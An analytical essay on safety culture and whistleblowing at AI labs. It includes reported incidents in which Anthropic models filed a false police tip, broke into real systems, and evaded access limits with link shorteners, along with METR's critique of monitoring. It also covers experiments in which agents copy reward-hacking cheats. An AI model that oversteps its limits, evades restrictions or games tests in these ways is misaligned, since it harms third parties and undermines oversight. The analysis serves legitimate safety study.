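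Long hours also increase the time when offices in different time zones are both at work. London is eight hours ahead of San Francisco, so if people in both cities start at nine and work for $L$ hours, they overlap for $L-8$ hours. A 90-hour week, spread over seven days, means almost 13 hours a day, which lengthens the overlap from the usual hour to nearly five. The offices would then talk far more, but the London staff would be doing so between five in the afternoon and ten at night, after a full day's work.

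### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how long a lab can take to find out what its model has done. Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips from the public.

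The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asking the police to get in touch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the site contained no description for anyone to match. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out sending forms.

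ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the police department's dates. The table adds Anthropic's announcements from the same weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three break-ins by its models during other tests | 12 |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports a fourth, and a search of 481 million test records | 53 |
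| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The department still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable, though the delay was closer to twelve weeks.

Detection took 72 of the 81 days, and Anthropic told the police nine days after discovery. Nothing public suggests that an employee knew and kept quiet. The problem was a lack of witnesses rather than a failure to report, a distinction that was hard to draw in ECI's survey of remote staff. The model sent the form on a Saturday at 11:27 p.m. in Philadelphia, when it was 8:27 p.m. in San Francisco and before dawn on Sunday in London, so a stricter attendance rule would probably not have helped an employee notice it.

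A colleague could have helped earlier by reviewing the list of things the model must not do, and might have asked about forms, much as the retailer's engineers questioned one another's code. We would learn more about the lab's culture from whether a second person read that list before the test than from where its staff worked.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended behaviour. The company's models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House and notified each government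 agency involved.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely. The explanation fits the Philadelphia case less well, because no restriction blocked the form. Nobody had thought to forbid what the model did, but any sensible employee would have known not to do it.

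Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This control works the same way in every office as soon as it takes effect. Sandia did something similar when it redesigned its processes to avoid gallium arsenide. Norms matter again when a team asks for an exception because its test is useless without the internet.

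### How Anthropic found the earlier break-ins

The three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July happened during tests of its models' hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but they were connected and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the break-ins to a misunderstanding with an outside partner that had built the tests.

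This case resembles the *Challenger* teleconference more than anything that happened between two offices of one lab. Anthropic and its partner each had some reason to rely on the other, and the risk moved between them as Grabowski and Roberts described. Cramton would call it a failure of mutual knowledge. One difference is that either side could easily have checked the network connection by trying to load a web page from inside the simulation.

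Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls the incidents "a failure of operational security" rather than using the misunderstanding as an excuse, and it describes new practices for outside evaluators. The company also faulted the models for explaining away evidence and being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test. The company used an AI agent to work quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. They included a fourth break-in, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

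Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe. The Philadelphia tip was by then several weeks old, and Anthropic did not discover it for another 19 days. The search may not have covered that transcript, or may have passed over it as too minor. In either case, a lab that looks only for severe incidents will miss the small irregularities that high-reliability organisations treat as information.

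The fourth break-in was discovered because Anthropic had to prepare its records for an outsider. This is one example rather than a controlled comparison, but it is the clearest case in this record of a practice that improved detection. The practice did not depend on office attendance and would work for a lab with any number of sites.

### What METR made of the risk report

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers how the company reviews a model before staff use it and how it monitors that use. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, from very low to low.

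Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgement in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

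METR had read a version of the report that included examples withheld from the public, and those examples made Jurkovic and colleagues think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Barkett and colleagues would call this structural secrecy. An engineer in a distant office who knows the lab's safety work only from its published reports could easily get the same overly favourable impression.

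The review was relatively light and rested only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after the company's comments, and none affected their conclusions. A lab with a defensive culture might well have used those powers, so Anthropic's restraint counts somewhat in its favour.

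METR has criticized other parts of these reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. METR had much better access for the August edition. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published this second review, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

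In the August report, Anthropic also admitted that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, it had run conversations with contractors, who work outside its offices, without the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web put the number of conversations at 133 million in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and considered this more serious than the change in the misalignment rating. The gap lasted longest where the company's own staff were least likely to be looking. It could have been a deliberate exception or an oversight, and the two would reflect differently on the company's culture.

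### Does the office matter?

METR assessed arguments and evidence about models. None of the sources quoted here, including METR, the BBC and the Philadelphia police, compared offices in London and San Francisco. The known failures happened between a lab and its partner, between a lab and its contractors, or in automated tests that no person was watching. They are equally compatible with safety norms diverging between offices and with location making no difference.

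Google DeepMind would be an obvious case to study because it was formed in 2023 when Google merged DeepMind, a London company, with Google Brain, a research group based in California. The two halves have since built the Gemini models together across eight time zones. The studies of mergers described earlier suggest that the two halves could have changed each other's norms, but they don't show which half's habits prevailed, or whether engineers in Mountain View and London would now treat a missing log in the same way.

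Even a lab that published the location of everyone involved in its serious incidents would struggle to answer the question. Suppose Anthropic's 200 people in London caused incidents at twice the rate of the other 5,100. London's expected share would be

$$\frac{2\times 200}{2\times 200+5100}\approx 7\%.$$

In ten incidents, that comes to an expected 0.7 from London, compared with 0.4 if the office were no different from the rest. That difference is too small to detect. A lab would have to measure something that happens far more often, such as how long staff in each office take to ask about an odd test run, and start before the other 600 people arrive.

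## How can staff in a distant office raise a safety concern?

An engineer in a distant office can raise a concern in nearly all the ways that colleagues at head office can, from talking to a manager to calling a journalist. Distance mostly affects how quickly anyone responds and which country's law protects the engineer afterwards. Suppose the engineer whose model switched off its own log in one of four hundred test runs works in London. It is Tuesday, and head office in San Francisco plans to release the model on Thursday.

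### Two days before the launch

The engineer would normally start with a manager. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the fullest that any large lab has published, advises staff to raise safety concerns in the ordinary course of work if they can, because resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". That is reasonable, but people in different offices tend to lack that context. A manager in San Francisco shares about an hour of the working day with London, so the engineer has only two chances to talk to them before the launch. A manager in London is easier to reach but may have no say in the decision. This is a particular risk in a foreign subsidiary, where the engineer's formal boss and the people who approve launches may work for different legal entities.

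OpenAI asks contractors who suspect misconduct to tell their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. It doesn't ask this of contractors with concerns about AI safety. If it did, a contractor's warning about a model would reach the lab through another company, and Rockwell's warning about ice on the *Challenger* launch tower lost much of its force as it was relayed.

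The engineer could also write directly to the safety team, which is easier if the lab has named one person to receive such messages. If nobody answers, or the engineer is afraid to sign the message, they can then use an anonymous channel. OpenAI's compliance team runs one called the Integrity Line and can exchange messages with people without learning who they are. Contractors can use it too, and time zones hardly matter.

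Anonymity is harder to keep in a small office. Suppose twelve people saw an unusual model run, and three of them work in London. A report that spells "behaviour" with a *u* probably came from one of those three. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's law, warns that companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters and that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

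When OpenAI's compliance staff receive a safety concern, they check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, rather than investigating the concern as they would a fraud. They can then pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. The engineer might therefore learn only that the right people knew about the missing log and chose to launch.

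Few employees can take a concern directly to the board. California requires large developers to share anonymous reports, and the company's responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a lab shared them only once a quarter, a report would take about six weeks on average to reach those officers and directors.

| Channel | First reply | Later news |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, suspected misconduct | Within 2 working days, as a target | An update within 30 days, in normal circumstances |
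| OpenAI, AI safety concern | No stated deadline | When the review ends |
| Anonymous channel under California law | No stated deadline | Every month |
| Company channel under EU law | Within 7 days | Within 3 months |
| Public authority under EU law | Within 7 days, with narrow exceptions | Within 3 months, or 6 in complex cases |

None of these deadlines would help before Thursday. A formal channel can get a lab to examine a recurring problem, but to delay this launch, the engineer needs someone in San Francisco to read the message that day and take it seriously.

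### California and New York

The law matters if the engineer takes the concern further or is punished for raising it. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects "covered employees" of companies that train the most powerful models, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to a manager, a covered colleague with the authority to investigate, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. An ordinary message to the head of safety can therefore be a legally protected disclosure.

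The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, bans retaliation and any contract that prevents such reports. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The statute also addresses remote staff, which is rare. A company must either display a notice of these rights in its workplaces and periodically send an equivalent to remote staff, or send every covered employee a written notice once a year.

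Nobody knows yet how many people the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI thinks its definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. An engineer who runs launch tests would probably qualify under all but the narrowest reading. But the law applies only to employment contracts under California law, and English law would normally govern a British subsidiary's contract with someone in London.

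The bill does not protect contractors, wherever they live. Legislators removed them from it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, even though labs often use contractors to attack and evaluate their models. Outside evaluators have no protection either, though the outside partner's staff might have been the first to notice the faulty setup before the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

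The threshold is also high, because a risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or badly injure over 50 people, or cause losses above $1 billion. One missing log is weak evidence of such a risk. The engineer might have a stronger case under another part of the law, where a critical safety incident can include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company must report such an incident to the state within 15 days. If it doesn't, any employee with a California contract can report the failure, even if they are not a "covered employee" under the law.

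The Institute for Law & AI found the penalties for retaliation weak. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act, which is 0.002% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee would probably deter retaliation more. It is also unclear what the Attorney General could do about a danger that breaks no law, though the office was hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

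New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the governor first signed protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. The amended version, signed in March 2026, dropped that section, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended law gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

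New York's AI law does not mention whistleblowers, but this matters less because the state already had a general whistleblower law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, that law is broader than California's general one. It covers contractors and protects people who report a danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. A contractor in New York may therefore be better protected than one in San Francisco.

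### Brussels and London

The EU's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the directive that it protects employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff who reasonably believe that what they report is true. An employer that punishes one of them must prove that the punishment was unrelated to the report.

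The protection can apply because of a person's contract or because of where they work. Someone in San Francisco with an Irish employment contract is covered, and so is someone in Dublin with an American one, but an engineer in London with an English contract normally is not. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, but staff can go straight to a public authority. They can go to the press if the company or the authority has failed to act in time, or if they reasonably fear imminent danger to the public, retaliation or a cover-up.

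These rights are less certain in practice. Each country has written the directive into its own law, and some have done so imperfectly. Before the August date, Koivula and Koch also thought it unclear whether the directive would protect someone who reported a risk from a model that a company used only internally. California's definition of catastrophic risk is clearer on this point, because it covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as deploying it.

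Staff can also write to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which opened in November 2025, accepts reports in any EU language from anyone professionally connected to such a company. People who report can stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

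The engineer in London could use this tool, but if the lab worked out who had written to Brussels, the engineer would have to rely on British law for protection.

That law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, protects "workers", including agency staff and some other contractors. They must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a wrong such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a likely danger to somebody's health or safety. Danger to one person is enough, and it can arise abroad, so danger from a model on a server in California could qualify. But the danger must be "likely", which makes it harder to protect disclosures about terrible but improbable harms.

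Disclosures to an employer qualify most easily for protection under the Act. It also protects disclosures to listed regulators within their fields, such as data protection or workplace safety. Disclosures to anyone else, including the press and probably the AI Office, must meet stricter conditions. The worker usually needs to have raised the matter already, or to have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. A confidentiality agreement cannot override these rights. British law does not require employers in general to run a reporting channel, so an engineer in London may have an anonymous line only because the lab chose to extend its own to that office.

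| Law | Contractors | Danger that breaks no law | Going to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Not protected | Covered employees only, above a high threshold | Not explicitly protected |
| New York | Protected by the general law | Protected by the general law | Not addressed in the RAISE Act |
| EU directive | Protected | Not protected | Protected in limited cases |
| United Kingdom | Agency staff and some others | Protected if harm to anyone is likely | Protected under strict conditions |

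A lab could remove most of these differences by promising all staff, whatever their office or type of contract, the strongest protection that any of them has by law. A lab that doesn't intend to retaliate would give up little by making this promise.

### A promise to have a healthy culture

The EU has also asked labs to make promises about culture itself. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and deals with "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause. In Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to make sure that the people who manage these risks take a reasoned and balanced approach. The code gives seven examples of what would indicate such a culture:

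- Leaders explain the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- The people who assess risks are independent enough, and have the right incentives, to do so without bias.
- In anonymous surveys, staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do it and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use the internal channels, and the company acts on what they report.
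- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The last example covers anyone who learned the information through work for the company, so it is broader than California's law and seems to include contractors. But all seven are only examples, so a company could keep its whistleblower policy private and still argue that it had a healthy culture.

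*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

Signatories also promise to keep track of their safety processes and key decisions so they can show the AI Office, if it asks, that they follow the code. For culture, the evidence could be survey results, the number of concerns staff raised and a record of what the company did about each. Kroll and colleagues' warning about scores applies here, because a lab can send a yearly reminder about its policy without anybody feeling safer.

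Company-wide figures can also hide a small office. Suppose 90% of 5,100 staff elsewhere are comfortable raising concerns, but only 40% of 200 in London are. The result for the whole company is

$$\frac{0.9\times 5100+0.4\times 200}{5300}\approx 88\%,$$

which looks excellent. The code does not require companies to break their results down by office, though the AI Office could ask them to.

### What the labs have published

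OpenAI was the first large lab to publish a reporting policy, in October 2024, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* It did so after a row about its exit agreements, which made departing staff promise not to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI has since dropped that rule. In January 2026 it expanded the policy from three pages to thirteen and added an appendix of country-specific rules, where someone in Dublin, for example, can look up which Irish bodies accept reports.

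Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower document. It covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025), a campaign group founded in Berlin. A month earlier, Anthropic had told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, about further protections it had not yet made public.

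The difference would matter to the engineer in London. OpenAI defines a safety concern as any good-faith worry that its technology could cause harm, and a worry about the missing log clearly fits. Anthropic's published document would apply only if the missing log, or the lab's response to it, broke the scaling policy. It may not have, because every score on the launch checklist was above the pass mark. An engineer at Anthropic may well have other channels, but a contractor considering a job there could not learn about them from this document.

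The other large labs have published less. AIWI's *AI Companies* lists no public policy for Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It lists none for Anthropic either, perhaps because the table predates Anthropic's document or because the document covers so little. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of November 2025, xAI answered that it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese lab Z.ai preferred not to answer. None of the six labs in AIWI's table had published what happened to the concerns its staff raised, so outsiders could not tell whether any of the channels worked.

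The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws that contained whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But in September 2025, Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, which included such protections. When AIWI campaigned for labs to publish their policies, a company it did not name sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

### From thirteen names to a thousand

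Some staff have gone public instead. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and outside organisations. SB 53 has since given covered employees in California part of what they asked for.

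By autumn 2026 dissent was far more common. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that more than 1,000 employees had backed a petition about "pacing the frontier". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. OpenAI researchers openly criticised a pro-AI political group, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled plans to give it another $25 million. Staff also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI replied that it had a lot of internal debate, "and that's a good thing", but that its policies depended on how fast the technology was advancing.

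The day before that report, OpenAI had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe.

In November the argument turned to unreleased models. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

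OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

### Is open dissent a bad sign?

Open dissent can look like proof that a safety culture is failing. People who trust their managers to act on a warning have little reason to sign a petition, and even less to talk to a journalist. Coxon left the company before he attacked its practices. Employees told Mills that executives were out of touch, which is the same gap between ranks that the expert panel found at Boeing.

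People in a bad culture often keep quiet, but Coxon's colleagues endorsed his criticism while they still worked at Anthropic, which they probably would not have done if they expected to be fired for it. The code of practice treats challenges to decisions as a sign of a healthy culture. The companies have also changed course, although Curi's sources say that public anger and a series of safety incidents also influenced executives.

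An outsider would need to know what happened to each concern before it became public, and what happened afterwards to the person who raised it, to tell a failing culture from a working one. Very little is known about how the concerns were handled before they became public. The evidence on what happened to the people who raised them is mixed, and Curi gives only OpenAI's account of the three dismissals. The best guess is that many people at these labs feel able to speak but doubt that it will change decisions about safety. That would fit Kroll and colleagues' argument that a company can still launch even when a team welcomes a warning.

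The public record also overrepresents people who are hard to replace. Curi describes elite researchers whose pay packages can reach hundreds of millions of dollars and whose employers badly need them. When one of these researchers criticises the company and keeps the job, a test engineer in London or a contractor hired for three months learns little about what would happen if they did the same, and may pay more attention to the three dismissals.

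## What changes when AI agents do much of the work?

At Anthropic, AI agents now produce far more work than the staff can read, so an odd test run may occur without anyone seeing it and raising a concern. Agents have also taken over many of the small tasks through which junior engineers used to learn a team's habits. The best evidence on this is Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which did not look at safety norms or compare offices. Claims about how agents affect the passing on of norms are therefore mostly inference, though recent experiments show that agents easily copy bad habits from one another.

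### Six agent hours for every employee hour

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the full study, the count of agent hours covers only sessions an employee ran directly. It includes the time agents spent generating text and using tools, adds up the hours of any helper agents, and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. The researchers calculated employees' hours by multiplying headcount by 40 hours a week.

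Ten helper agents that run side by side for an hour count as ten hours. Some of Anthropic's staff also work far more than 40 hours a week, and if the average were 60, the ratio of agent hours to staff hours would fall from six to four. But the count omits agents that run without an employee directing them. The ratio fairly measures how busy the agents are, but not how much of the lab's work they do.

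Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The number of technical hires still grew because the company tripled in size in a year, according to passages quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). About a third of the managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. The junior share hardly changed in non-technical departments.

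Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person's input, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) gives the results in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*: 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

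An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours a week would get through about 9% of that output. If they chose what to read at random, they would have about a 9% chance of coming across a particular odd run. Staff don't need to read everything, and instead of choosing at random, they build tools and set up further agents to decide what deserves a person's attention. Whoever writes the instructions for those tools decides whether a missing log is worth mentioning, which used to be up to the engineer looking at the results. The agents aren't yet good at judging what is worth mentioning. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger.

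Anthropic sells the agents it studied, and it published the study while preparing to list its shares. Researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the company's motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Anthropic released totals and charts but no underlying data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the figures. Junior hiring has probably fallen at other companies too, since people at 58 companies interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) also described few layoffs but reduced hiring. However, Anthropic ran those interviews as well, and all 58 companies use Claude.

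### Fewer juniors, more instructions

Junior engineers learn norms partly from colleagues' comments on their code, as the study of the online retailer found. A junior who no longer writes routine code gets no comments on it. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). Staff now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues, and some reported less mentoring as a result. One said that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often". Some also worried about losing the skills they needed to write and criticise code.

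The juniors who remain have more people to learn from. For each junior technical employee, there were just under four at higher levels in early 2025 and about six by mid-2026. But most staff at such a fast-growing company are new, and many of the senior ones must be learning its norms themselves. Hochstein also warns that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of senior engineers.

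Some contact between people has increased. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who manage nobody spent 16% more. Employees with at least a year's service were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. These moves could create bridging ties like those Microsoft's staff neglected when they began working from home.

When AI agents do much of the work, more discussion may take place in writing, which might help a distant office. Wilmers and colleagues describe private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace", because agents can't use what nobody wrote down. An engineer in London can read a written discussion the next morning. But people may hesitate to mention a half-formed doubt in a channel that keeps everything.

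The lab also has to tell its agents how to work. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of employees' Claude sessions spent on "meta-work", or managing agents, rose from 10% to 22%. Meta-work includes writing reusable instructions for Claude and documenting how a team does things, but it also includes planning and building dashboards, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the lab's standards are now in writing.

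| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Juniors are a smaller share of technical staff | Measured, from Anthropic's own records |
| Agents write more than engineers can read | Estimated, from Anthropic's usage logs |
| Juniors ask colleagues fewer questions | Some staff said so in interviews; nobody counted |
| Staff discuss less code with one another | Inferred |
| More standards take the form of written instructions | Partly measured, through a broad category |
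| Newcomers learn safety norms less well | Inferred |

A lab could easily test the fourth step by counting the comments people write on each other's code, as the researchers at the retailer did. Engineers at Anthropic now commit about five times as much code as they did in December 2025. Unless they also review five times as much, each change gets less human attention.

### What engineers leave out of a prompt

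Written instructions work only if people write down what they know. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found in *From Preventive to Reactive* that software engineers often don't. They interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them use an AI coding assistant on realistic tasks. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although some had just described the relevant dangers in the interview.

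Only two of the engineers caught security problems that the task description had not mentioned. One, who had only about a year and a half of experience, saw that the AI's code trusted whatever user ID arrived with a request, so anybody could edit anybody else's profile. The other finished the task, then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained and learned of a kind of attack he had not considered.

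Bappy and colleagues conclude that coding assistants lead engineers to think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. If they are right, this thinking is left to the stage when engineers, judging by Anthropic's figures, have the least attention to spare.

The study is small and exploratory. It had no comparison group of engineers working without AI, who might also have forgotten about security. Experience did not reliably predict who caught the problems, but the study had little chance of detecting a link because only two of the 14 participants caught them and none had more than five years' experience.

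Several of the engineers had invented precautions that no organisation had taught them. One took away his agent's permission to write files after it made changes he had not intended, and another wrote a configuration file to constrain the agent before starting. Bappy and colleagues want companies to turn these habits into shared prompt templates and review checklists, and to set clear policies on what information staff may give to AI tools. They also want the tools to run a security check automatically after generating code.

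These proposals would suit a lab with several offices, because a template written in London is just as easy to use in San Francisco. Templates help less with the unspoken assumptions that Schein placed at the deepest level of culture. An engineer who thinks a missing log obviously needs investigating is unlikely to think of telling an agent so. The instructions behind the false police tip in Philadelphia left out an assumption of this kind.

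### One accepted cheat

Agents also learn from each other's work. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions recorded beforehand. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, each a separate session with an AI model, and about 80% of the sessions used a single OpenAI model.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, where the system marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

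Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In the first team experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat deterred other agents much less than a manager might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the teammate who cheated.

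Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat a reviewer's acceptance of a cheat as permission. Another possibility is that agents learn from the record a method that works when every honest attempt fails, which would explain why they also copied cheats the reviewer had rejected. This would be a problem for a lab that shares detailed incident reviews with everyone, because engineers can learn what to look for from a review of how a model switched off its log, but an agent could also learn how to do it. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

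Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked there as accepted.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among the rest, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Part of that gap could arise because cheating was easier on some problems, since Vaid controlled only where the first cheater sat.

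One example of cheating was usually enough for it to spread among these agents, whereas people may need to see several examples before they adopt a habit that requires personal sacrifice. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86%, and two more raised it only to 94%. Cheating also spread somewhat further in random networks than in clustered ones, as expected if one example is enough, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

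### How far agents resemble colleagues

Vaid compares these results with research on people, who also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. The financial advisers who gained colleagues with a history of fraud are an example, but their own fraud rate rose by only 38%, to about 2.5%.

The experiments probably exaggerate how often agents would cheat in ordinary work, because they gave the agents no honest way to pass. In a Google DeepMind case study, 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems, and cheating arose without anyone planting it. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the cheating spread through a shared library and later through messages between agents, and other agents protested. The agents that reported the cheat had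 no tools to stop it from spreading, according to Vaid.

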